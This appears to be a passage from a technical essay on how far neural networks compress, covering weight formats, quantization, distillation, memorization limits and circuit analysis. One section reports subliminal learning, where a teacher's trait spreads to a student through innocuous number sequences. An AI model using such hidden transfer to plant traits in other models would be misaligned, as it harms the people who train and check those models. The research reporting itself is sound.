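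When the function does fix the weights, one of the earlier inequalities also holds in reverse. A receiver with a program for the exact function can run a procedure like Rolnick and Körding's on it and recover the weights, so

K(weights) ≤ K(exact function) + bits for the order and scales + c

For such a network, compressing the exact function is almost the same task as compressing the weights. The weights may still be compressible, but compressing the function instead would make the result almost no smaller.

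These results need two networks to agree on only part of the input space. Phuong and Lampert require agreement on some solid region of it, and *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which agreement on a chosen domain is enough. But the networks must agree exactly at every point of the region, which for photographs would include countless images of static. The guarantee no longer holds if the networks agree only approximately, or only on the inputs they actually receive.

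### The same weights in a smaller file

The usual storage format wastes space even if every weight has to be preserved exactly. Most large language models store their weights in BFloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a mantissa. The exponent gives a power of two, and the mantissa gives a position between that power and the next. For example, 0.15625 is 2⁻³ × 1.25, so the exponent encodes −3 and the mantissa encodes 0.25.

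*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information each of these parts carries in recent models. The measure was Shannon entropy, the average number of bits per symbol that an ideal code needs if it uses only how often each symbol occurs. The sign and mantissa used nearly all of their bits, but the eight-bit exponent carried only about 2.6 bits of information. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred, and a few of these accounted for most of the weights.

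The DFloat11 format gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes, and leaves the sign and mantissa alone. This reduces storage from 16 bits per weight to about 11. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B shrink from 812 to 551 gigabytes. The graphics processor restores the exact weights just before using them, so the outputs are identical to the last bit, and the function and mechanism are unchanged.

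The saving has little to do with what the models learned. If you draw random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and store them in BFloat16, their exponents have an entropy of about 2.5 bits, regardless of the width of the curve. The figure for real models is 2.6 bits, so a file of random numbers would shrink about as much. The forum commenter was probably right to suspect that ZIP was exploiting the number format.

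Eleven bits per weight is still only an upper bound. DFloat11 encodes each exponent separately, so it can't exploit any relation between weights, such as four of them forming a rotation.

### Fewer bits, nearly the same behaviour

Compressing a network much further usually means changing its weights. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Both change the exact function the network computes, ideally while keeping its outputs on ordinary inputs close enough to the originals.

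Most benchmark studies of language models describe rounding to 8 bits as fairly safe, but Zhang and colleagues, who are promoting a lossless alternative, collect cases where it did some harm. On a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B had a rating of 1277 for coding, against 1293 for the original. That gap is small. On the usual scale for such ratings, it means that people prefer the original about 52% of the time. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 48.8% to 44.3% on a set of mathematics, science and programming tests, but the method also rounded the numbers passing through the network, so rounding the weights may not account for the whole loss.

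Engineers also use 4-bit formats widely, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions work in which models with fewer than 2 bits per parameter kept much of their usefulness. Quantization has no single limit, because a model needs fewer bits to keep much of its usefulness than to show no detectable difference from the original.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) cites large savings from combining pruning, quantization and retraining in older image classifiers. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the weights shrank by 95%, from 8.6 million bits to about 400,000, with 98.4% accuracy before and after. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they shrank by 97%, from 428 million bits to 14 million, with an accuracy of about 93%. These networks had far more weights than such easy tasks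 require, so the percentages may not carry over to a language model.

Retraining also changes what is being compressed. A pruned network that has been retrained may be as accurate as the original but make different mistakes. It is then a short description of a system that performs equally well, but only an approximate description of the original network's behaviour.

### Training with only a few free numbers

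Instead of shrinking a finished network, one can limit how much training is allowed to choose. Li and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They treat a network's D weights as a point in a D-dimensional space, and let training move only within a random slice of this space that has a much smaller dimension d:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the random starting point, z is a list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random table that converts those d numbers into a change to all D weights. Training adjusts only z. Li and colleagues repeated the training with larger values of d until it first produced good networks, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

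*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) explains why a small d can be enough. A random slice would almost certainly miss a single solution, but a large network has many solutions, which together form a high-dimensional set. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always hits a given plane but misses a given curve. Suppose a network with 1,000 weights solves its task whenever ten independent equations in the weights hold. The solutions then form a 990-dimensional set, and a random slice needs only about ten dimensions to meet it.

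To transmit such a network, a sender needs only z and the random seed that generates θ₀ and P. From the measurements of Li and colleagues, Blier and Ollivier calculate 9,280 bits for MNIST, which is 290 numbers at 32 bits each. That is about a fortieth of the length of the pruned network, but the accuracy was only 90%, compared with 98.4% for the pruned network. For CIFAR-10 they calculate 92,800 bits, with an accuracy of 70%.

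So an intrinsic dimension gives an upper bound on the shortest description of some network that reaches a chosen score. It doesn't measure how far an existing network compresses. It also isn't a minimum, because a well-chosen slice might need fewer dimensions than a random one. The same is true of Lillicrap and Kording's floor of 100,000 parameters.

The result shows that looking at the weights alone can be misleading. Almost every weight in one of these networks is a different, random-looking number, so someone who didn't know the seed would find the file about as hard to compress as any other, just as a general-purpose compressor fails on the digits of π.

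### How precisely the loss fixes the weights

Another measure of compressibility is how precisely one must specify the trained weights to keep the loss low. The loss is the average penalty for wrong or unconfident outputs.

Suppose the sender and receiver share a long list of random weight settings, and the sender transmits the position of the first one whose loss is within the tolerance. If a fraction f of all settings is within the tolerance, this takes about log₂(1/f) bits.

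- If the loss is a² + b², both weights have to be close to zero. The good settings form a tiny disc, which covers less than a millionth of the square, and the message takes about 20 bits.
- If the loss is (ab)², it's enough for one of the weights to be close to zero. The good settings form a cross along the two axes, which covers about 1/126 of the square, and the message takes 7 bits.

The loss (ab)² arises when a unit has input weight a and output weight b and should contribute nothing. Setting either weight to zero removes the unit's contribution, and the other weight can then take any value.

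Reducing the tolerance to a quarter of its value makes the message two bits longer for a² + b², but only about one bit longer for (ab)². The number of bits added each time the tolerance is halved is called the *local learning coefficient*, λ. It is 1 for a² + b² and ½ for (ab)². For a network with k weights that all mattered independently, it would be k/2.

The local learning coefficient, λ, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters give the same function. Earlier theory on two-part codes, which describe a model and then whatever it leaves unpredicted, mostly covered models without this redundancy. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that neural networks have a two-part code whose extra length depends on λ. In the standard theory, this extra length grows like λ·log₂(n) for n training examples, so a network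 with a billion weights can have a short description if λ is small.

Unlike intrinsic dimension, λ describes the region around one particular set of trained weights. But the theorem describes the limit of infinite data, and researchers can only estimate λ for a real network. "Good enough" also still means a low average loss.

### What an average loss can hide

An average can stay almost the same while the network changes a lot on a few inputs. A language model's loss is the average number of bits needed to encode the next token using the model's probabilities. If compression raises the loss by 0.001 bits per token, every token may have become very slightly harder to predict, or one token in 10,000 may need ten extra bits while the rest need the same number as before. Ten extra bits mean that the correct token has become about a thousand times less likely, so a probability of 50% would fall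 to about 0.05%.

New correct answers can also offset new errors, leaving accuracy unchanged. If a classifier was right on 90 of 100 images, and after compression gets three of those wrong and three of the other ten right, its accuracy is still 90%, but comparing the two networks' answers image by image would show six changes.

Some kinds of input don't appear in the test. If a certain kind of request makes up one in a million inputs, a test with 100,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none.

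A model can learn rare and quite specific things. Morris and colleagues trained a small language model on web text that was mostly English but contained a Japanese sentence about a hostel. Given only the first token, the model could reproduce the whole sequence. Losing this ability in a compressed copy would hardly have changed the average loss.

### A lower limit from random data

All the numbers so far are upper bounds, because someone might still find a shorter description. To show that a network's behaviour can't be compressed beyond some point, you need data whose description length is known, such as random data.

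If a network reproduces N random bits, a description of its behaviour is enough to reconstruct them. By the counting argument, those bits almost certainly have no description much shorter than N bits, so describing the behaviour also takes about N bits.

The argument also works if the network remembers the data only partly. Say the data take H bits, and only H − M bits for someone who can consult the network's predictions. The network then accounts for M bits. If B is the length of a description of its behaviour, a sender could transmit that description and then the remaining H − M bits, and the receiver would have all the data. Random data can't be sent in noticeably fewer than H bits, so

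B + (H − M) ≥ H, and therefore B ≥ M

up to a small constant.

Morris and colleagues measured M for small language models. They trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model by OpenAI, on sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits and each sequence contained 704. The sequences had no pattern to learn, so a model could predict a token only by memorising it. The models had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. They increased the number of sequences until the number of bits a model memorised stopped growing, and took that maximum as the model's capacity.

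Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for models trained in 16-bit precision and 3.8 for models trained in 32-bit precision, so the 16 additional bits per parameter added only about 0.3 bits of capacity.

One of the larger models had 6.86 million parameters and memorised 25.1 million bits. Its weight file takes up 110 million bits at 16 bits per weight, so no description of its behaviour on the training sequences can be much shorter than 23% of the file. DFloat11 would compress the file to about 70% of its size, and better methods could close part of the gap between 70% and 23%.

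A network doesn't have to use its whole capacity, though. If the same model had memorised only 1,000 random sequences, the sender could describe its behaviour on them by listing them, which takes 704,000 bits, or 0.6% of the file. The lower limit depends on what a network has stored, and the network's size only limits how much it can store.

Allen-Zhu and Li made a similar measurement with facts in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They used artificial datasets of facts with three parts, such as a person's name, an attribute and its value. They found that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after quantization to 8 bits, and that the models could use this knowledge in other tasks. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

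The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on how often each fact appears in training and on the task. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, but only 1 bit with 100. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for small models that had to memorise random labels. Ordinary training may also fail to find the best way to store data, so a network of the same size might be able to hold more.

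### From random data to natural text

Training a network on random data shows how much it can store, and the resulting behaviour can't be compressed beyond a known point. This doesn't establish that a model trained on natural text fills its capacity with incompressible material, because text is full of patterns and nobody knows the length of its shortest description.

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment on web text with duplicates removed. To separate memorised details from general patterns, they compared each model with a reference model, usually a larger one with much more training data. They counted a sequence as memorised to the extent that the model being tested predicted it better than the reference model did. As the training set grew, the memorised total rose towards the model's capacity, then fell because the model began to learn patterns that many sequences share. The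 sequences it memorised most had unusual tokens, and 17 of the top 20 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

If the receiver already has the reference model, and that model approximates text in general well, the counting argument still applies to the memorised part but not to the patterns. Some of the patterns must be very compressible. Morris and colleagues mention that a model can add two numbers without having seen that particular sum, and the rules of addition are short.

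However, their method counts a fact as a general pattern whenever the reference model can also predict it. The capital of Burkina Faso appears in many documents, so a good reference model can predict it, and the method doesn't count it as something the small model memorised. But it's as arbitrary as the facts about balloons, and can't be derived from any principle. Much of what the method counts as generalisation could therefore be as incompressible as random tokens.

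Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate is more useful for facts of this kind. If English Wikipedia and textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, that knowledge would fit into 1.75 gigabytes. This is within the range of 90 kilobytes to 30 gigabytes that follows from Lillicrap and Kording's figures. It's also an eighth of the 7-billion-parameter model's file size, so even if the model had learned all these facts, they wouldn't explain well why it needs the other seven eighths.

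At 3.6 bits per parameter, the earlier 8-billion-parameter model would have a capacity of about 29 billion bits. Its raw training data are about 9,000 times that size, so it could have memorised only a tiny part of them word for word. This estimate extrapolates from models several hundred times smaller, and Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other architectures or training methods.

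The capacity isn't an upper limit on the length of the behaviour's description either, because it measures how much a model stores about its data, and the outputs may also depend on random details of training. Two models trained on the same text with different random seeds give slightly different probabilities, and a description with a strict tolerance has to include those differences.

### Transmitting labels without transmitting weights

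Blier and Ollivier show how much it matters whether the data have patterns. In their set-up, Alice and Bob both have the 60,000 MNIST training images, but only Alice has the labels, which say what digit each image shows. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Each label is one of ten digits, so without a model it takes 3.3 bits to send, or 199,000 bits for all of them.

If Alice trains a network that predicts the labels well, she can send its weights, and then correct the few mistakes. But even a pruned network takes 400,000 bits, twice as many as the labels. *Prequential coding* avoids sending the weights:

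1. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first few labels without using a model.
3. Both train the same network on these labels.
4. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, that label costs log₂(1/p) bits, which is close to zero when the network is confident and right.
5. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and Alice sends the next batch, until Bob has them all.

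Blier and Ollivier compare how many bits different methods need. The figures for methods that send weights separately are minimums, since they leave out the bits needed to correct mistakes. The variational method sends each weight only as precisely as needed.

| Method | MNIST: bits | MNIST: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: bits | CIFAR-10: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
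| All weights at 32 bits | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Pruned and quantized weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Training in a random slice | over 9,280 | 90% | over 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

Prequential coding takes about 1/100 as many bits as the pruned weights on MNIST and about 1/300 as many on CIFAR-10. The methods use different networks, but the prequential networks are at least as accurate as any of the others.

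No method could send random labels for these images in noticeably fewer than 199,000 bits, so describing a network that had memorised them would take at least that many. The real labels take 4,100 bits. A lower limit from random data can therefore be about fifty times too high for a network of the same size that has learned real labels.

At the end, Bob has all the images and labels, so with Alice's random seed he can repeat her training and get exactly her final weights. Almost all the information he was missing was in the labels, which took a few thousand bits to send. A receiver without the images would also need their 376 million bits. As *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) notes, the method assumes that the receiver knows the architecture, the optimizer (the learning rule) and how to choose the starting weights.

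The 4,100 bits encode both the labels and the final network. To estimate the network's share, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) subtracts the number of bits the same data would take if the receiver had the finished network from the start. Suppose each label takes 3 bits at first, and this falls steadily to 0.1 bits over the first 1,000 labels and stays there. The estimate for the network is the total excess over 0.1 bits per label, which is ½ × 2.9 × 1,000 = 1,450 bits. The paper recommends this as a crude estimate and says it isn't rigorous.

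*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes part of the idea precise by proving that the excess code length, or prequential regret, is an upper bound on a description length of the trained weights. This description length assumes that the receiver already knows which weights the training procedure tends to produce on the given inputs, so the message only has to pick out one of them.

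## Distillation: similar behaviour in a smaller network

Distillation trains a second, smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a trained network, the teacher. Unlike pruning and quantization, which edit the trained network's weights, it doesn't use those weights. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 trained a small model on the predictions of a large ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged).

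Hinton and his co-authors suspected that people had neglected this approach because they identified a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a network of a different form could hold the same knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, so distillation aims for a shorter description of the network's behaviour.

### How the student learns

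A classifier gives every class a probability, including the wrong ones. Hinton and colleagues point out that a good classifier rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The teacher's probabilities contain this information, which is missing from the label "BMW".

For each training input, distillation works as follows:

1. Run the teacher and record its logits, which are raw scores v₁, v₂, …, one per class.
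2. Turn the scores into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T), where T is a number called the temperature.
3. Run the student on the same input and turn its own scores into probabilities qᵢ, using the same temperature.
4. Adjust the student's weights a little to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1, like an ordinary classifier.

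Raising the temperature T makes the small probabilities larger. Suppose the teacher gives a handwritten 2 scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 2 for "7". At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.03%, and the student would learn little beyond the correct answer. At T = 4 they are 74%, 16% and 10%, so the student also learns that this 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7.

The loss is

−T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − a log q(correct class)

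The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor T² compensates for a higher temperature, which shrinks the adjustments by about that factor. At very high temperatures, minimizing the first term amounts to matching the teacher's raw scores. The optional second term rewards the correct answer at a temperature of 1, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results when its weight a was small.

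In this version, the student gets no information about the teacher's weights or hidden neurons. Some variants also train the student's hidden layers to resemble the teacher's.

For the MNIST digits, the teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and made 67 errors on 10,000 test images. A network with two hidden layers of 800 neurons made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, without any of the teacher's safeguards against overfitting, and 74 when it also learned from the teacher. This smaller network has about 1.3 million weights, compared with the teacher's 2.4 million.

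Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong. Most of these errors came from its bias for the class "3" being too low, and after they raised the bias it got only 14 wrong. They chose the new bias using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Still, the student had learned to recognise a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

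### Equal scores, different answers

A student that scores as well as its teacher may not give the same answers. If one classifier makes 67 errors on a set of 10,000 images and another makes 74, they disagree on at least 7 images and at most 141 (about 1.4%), because they agree whenever both are right. But if two classifiers are each right about 75% of the time, they could disagree on nearly half of the images.

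Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how closely students match their teachers, mainly by how often both gave the same top answer on test inputs, right or wrong. They mostly trained students on the teacher's outputs without the correct labels, so that matching the teacher was the only goal. They often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that it was certainly large enough to match.

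Distillation worked on an easy task. A small digit classifier learned to give the same answer as its teacher on over 99% of test images. The teacher was only about 85% accurate, so the small classifier also copied most of the teacher's errors.

On harder tasks, the student did not match its teacher as closely. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% when a single network taught another with the same architecture. With an ensemble of five teachers, the best training method reached 86% agreement. On ImageNet, the teacher was 74.8% accurate and its student 75.3%, but they agreed on only 85.5% of the images. Comparing their accuracy alone would not reveal that they give different answers on about one image in seven.

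Even 85% agreement overstates how much the student copied, because any two good classifiers agree on easy images. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled another student from a separately trained teacher and compared its answers with the original teacher's. In many cases, this student agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the student trained to imitate that teacher did.

A student can also be more accurate than its teacher, which it couldn't be if it copied the teacher perfectly. When a single network taught another with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, the students that agreed less with their teacher were more accurate. When the teacher was an ensemble much better than any single network, closer agreement tended to improve accuracy, though the student with the highest agreement wasn't always the most accurate.

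### Why the student fails to match

The student's size can't explain the low agreement, since a network with the teacher's architecture could have the same weights and agree with it completely. A lack of training images explains only a small part of it. Adding artificial images improved agreement on the test images, but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images. With heavily distorted images, agreement fell to 60% on the images the student was trained on.

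Stanton and colleagues concluded that the main problem was optimisation, meaning that training doesn't find the weights that would match. They tested this with a smaller network, which agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

θ(student) = λ·θ(teacher) + (1 − λ)·θ(random)

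With λ at 0.25 or below, the student still ended up disagreeing a lot. With λ at 0.375, it reached nearly 100% agreement.

So a network of the student's size could match the teacher perfectly, but ordinary training did not find it. A failed distillation is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour needs a large network.

This affects Lillicrap and Kording's claim that people can't readily compress ImageNet networks below about 100,000 parameters. They don't state how accurate the compressed network has to be, and they point to one work as a possible exception. The works they cite in support include the 2015 distillation paper, whose main distillation experiments are on digits and speech. The later studies discussed here don't settle the matter, because the ImageNet students of Stanton and colleagues have about 25 million weights and the recent work on scaling concerns language models with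 at least 143 million. A proper test would train students with fewer than 100,000 weights and report both their accuracy and their agreement with a teacher.

The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of description length. Lillicrap and Kording cite SqueezeNet, an image classifier from 2016. According to the title of its paper, it matches the accuracy of an older network, AlexNet, with 50 times fewer parameters and a file of under half a megabyte. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, so SqueezeNet has roughly 1.2 million. A network with 100,000 parameters stored at 32 bits each takes up 0.4 megabytes, so its description is about as long as SqueezeNet's, even though it has about a twelfth as many parameters.

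### Distilling language models

A language model predicts the next token, so a student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is a large controlled study of this, covering teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. It gives a formula for the student's loss on ordinary text, based on the student's size, the amount of text it trains on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on the teacher's loss.

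A better teacher improved the student at first, but past some point it made the student worse. This is called the capacity gap. The difference between the teacher's and student's probabilities grew steadily as the teachers improved. So over the range where a better teacher still helped, students predicted text better while matching their teachers less closely.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the gap depends on training as well as size, because a student that trains for longer can benefit from a different teacher. The size of the best student someone has trained therefore partly depends on how much training they could do. Busbridge and colleagues also found that with enough text or computing power, training directly on the text does at least as well as distillation, so a good small model doesn't then require a teacher. The formula doesn't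 cover whether the student shares its teacher's quirks.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) also looked at agreement in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics, common sense and following instructions. Distillation raised the average mathematics score by 10.4% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.2% for one with 7 billion. On easy arithmetic, some students matched up to 94.5% of their teachers' answers. But students that agreed more with their teachers didn't score higher on any of the six mathematics tests, and they scored significantly lower on two. This may be partly because a student that copies a weak teacher also copies its mistakes.

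They also measured how much wording the teachers' and students' written reasoning shared, and found no significant relation between this overlap and the students' scores. They interpret this as a sign that distillation may not preserve the teacher's way of reasoning. The measure is crude, since two models can describe the same steps in different words. Written reasoning is also an output, so even identical reasoning would only show similar behaviour, and the two networks might still compute it differently.

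A student and teacher with similar average scores can still differ in ways that matter in use. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers have developed training methods to prevent such shortcuts. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight of these methods on four datasets and found that distillation often failed to preserve their effect. In many cases the student relied on misleading correlations more than its teacher did. Three changes helped, including starting the student from the teacher's weights.

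### A decision tree that people can read

A student need not be a neural network. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017) uses a decision tree as the student so that people can follow its decisions. Each branch point has a filter, a grid with one weight for each pixel of the image. The tree multiplies the pixels by these weights, adds up the results and a bias, and converts the total into a probability of going right instead of left. Each path ends at a fixed list of probabilities for the ten digits. To classify an image, the tree uses the list at the end of the most probable path.

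Training adjusts all the filters and lists together. On MNIST, with trees eight questions deep, the results were:

| Model | Test accuracy | Errors per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (the teacher) | 99.21% | 79 |
| Tree trained with the network's help | 96.76% | 324 |
| Tree trained on the labels alone | 94.45% | 555 |

Distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network, but the distilled tree still makes four times as many errors as the network. The drop in accuracy was much larger on a harder task, recognising capital letters from a list of measurements, where an ensemble of networks reached 95.9% and the distilled tree reached 81.0%.

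Some of the tree's questions are easy to interpret. One filter in a smaller tree separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. But the whole tree has eight levels of questions, which require 255 filters with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 numbers. Explaining a single decision takes only eight filters, or about 6,300 numbers, which one can view as eight small pictures. Lillicrap and Kording cite this paper for their claim that even digit classifiers can't readily be compressed into a readable form. That's a fair reading given the lost accuracy and the 255 filters, although one path through the tree is much more readable than the network.

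The account also describes only the tree. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network, which is why they built it. On at least 245 of the 10,000 test images, the network is right and the tree is wrong, so the path through the tree explains an answer that the network didn't give. Even when the two agree, the path doesn't show how the network reached its answer.

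*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes a different way to get a tree, using the network's internal activity as well as its outputs. The method assumes that the network represents the tree's intermediate steps in a simple form, as weighted sums of its neurons' outputs. If so, the resulting tree would be evidence about the network's mechanism. The soft decision tree doesn't provide this evidence because it doesn't require the assumption.

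### Preferences that pass through numbers

A student trained only on a teacher's outputs for one kind of input can also copy behaviour that seems unrelated to that input. Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the set-up. The experimenters give a teacher some trait, such as a preference for cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They train a student on these sequences and then ask it about animals, and it often shows the same preference.

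The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same model. To see why, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. It outputs a + b on questions about numbers and a on questions about cats. Training the teacher on cats raises its a to 1, so it now also outputs 1 on numbers. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 is then trained to output 1 on numbers. Both weights affect this output equally, so training raises each to ½. The student's output on cats therefore rises from 0 to ½, even though its training included no questions about cats. If the model used different weights for the two kinds of question, the same training might not change its output on cats.

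More generally, if the teacher and student share a starting point and the teacher has moved only a small step from it, a small training step on the teacher's outputs usually moves the student partly in the same direction, and can't move it in the opposite direction, whatever the inputs are.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which come in versions with different starting weights and training data. For each pairing, they trained many students and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's favourite animal, and the median increase in probability among those students.

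| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

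The effect can therefore occur without shared weights, but it is much weaker. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also from 2026, had argued that shared weights are required. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a preference into arbitrary changes in the numbers, which only a similar network can trace back to the preference. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number occurred, the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference. OLMo students acquired 5–36%, so what carries the preference seems to differ between models.

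Stanton and colleagues had found no benefit from shared starting weights. Their students agreed with the teacher on about 77% of test images whether or not they started from the same random weights as the teacher. The two findings are compatible because the argument about small steps applies only to a subliminal teacher, which is usually a finished model given a little extra training. Stanton and colleagues' teachers had trained all the way from random weights to a finished classifier.

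The number sequences are a short message that changes the student's behaviour on animals, but the message works best when the student already has almost all of the teacher's weights. Most people would learn nothing about cats from reading the same numbers. Checking a student only on the kind of data it trained on can therefore miss other things it has learned.

### What a small student proves

A student's weights, together with a program of length c that runs its architecture, describe the teacher's behaviour to within the measured disagreement:

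K(teacher's behaviour, within the tolerance) ≤ bits in the student's weights + c

At 32 bits per weight, the MNIST student's weights take up about 41 million bits, compared with 77 million for its teacher. The student's top answer differs from the teacher's on at most 1.4% of the test images, though the probabilities may differ more. For the ImageNet student, the figure is 14.5%. An appended list of corrections would fix only the images on the list and would grow with every new one.

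The bound doesn't cover the teacher's weights, exact function or mechanism. As in the 100-neuron example, networks can differ in all three and still give the same outputs on every input they receive.

The student's mechanism is also unexplained. The MNIST student has 1.3 million trained weights, and finding out how it recognises a 3 is the same kind of problem as it was for the teacher.

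## Circuits: one behaviour explained by a small part of the network

Researchers learn little about how a teacher network works by studying its distilled student, but they can look inside the teacher itself. Understanding a whole network is usually too hard, so they pick one narrow behaviour and search for a circuit, a small set of components that produces it.

### Finding and testing a circuit

The usual procedure has five steps:

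1. Choose a task and collect prompts for it.
2. Choose a score, such as how strongly the network prefers the right answer to a particular wrong one.
3. Switch off one component or connection at a time and see how far the score falls. Researchers call this ablation.
4. Keep the components that matter, then look for earlier components that feed them.
5. Switch off everything else at once and measure how much of the score remains.

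Researchers can switch off a component in several ways. Zero ablation sets its output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation, also called patching, replaces it with the component's output on a different prompt.

The choice of prompts affects which components are in the circuit. In the 100-neuron network, the circuit for |x| contains two neurons for inputs between −1 and 1, but only one of them for inputs between 0 and 1.

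The circuit also depends on the value used to replace a neuron's contribution. The other network for |x| had a neuron that always contributes −1. Setting that contribution to zero makes every output too large by 1, so zero ablation puts the neuron in the circuit. Its average contribution is −1, so mean ablation changes nothing and leaves it out. Whether the neuron belongs in the circuit depends on whether producing the constant counts as part of the task.

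*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes such a case in a tiny language model whose weights came from a hand-written program instead of training. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input, so it belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Earlier researchers had graded three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods were based on resampling, and all three seemed to fail. Miller and his co-authors adapted two of the methods to work on connections and graded all three against the resampling circuit, which each method then found perfectly.

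### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that do this, using 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects.

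GPT-2 small is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token of the text, and each of its 12 layers adds to these numbers. A layer contains 12 attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons, called an MLP. At each token, an attention head assigns a score to that token and every earlier one, and copies information mainly from those with high scores. Researchers say the head "attends to" those tokens. The MLP processes each token separately.

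Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, the raw score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The right name's average probability among all possible tokens was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model and task. This is lower than 99.3%, probably because the right name must also outscore every other word.

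They traced the circuit backwards from the output. They ran the model on a prompt, but replaced what one head sends to a chosen destination with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, that path mattered. They found a procedure with three main steps:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
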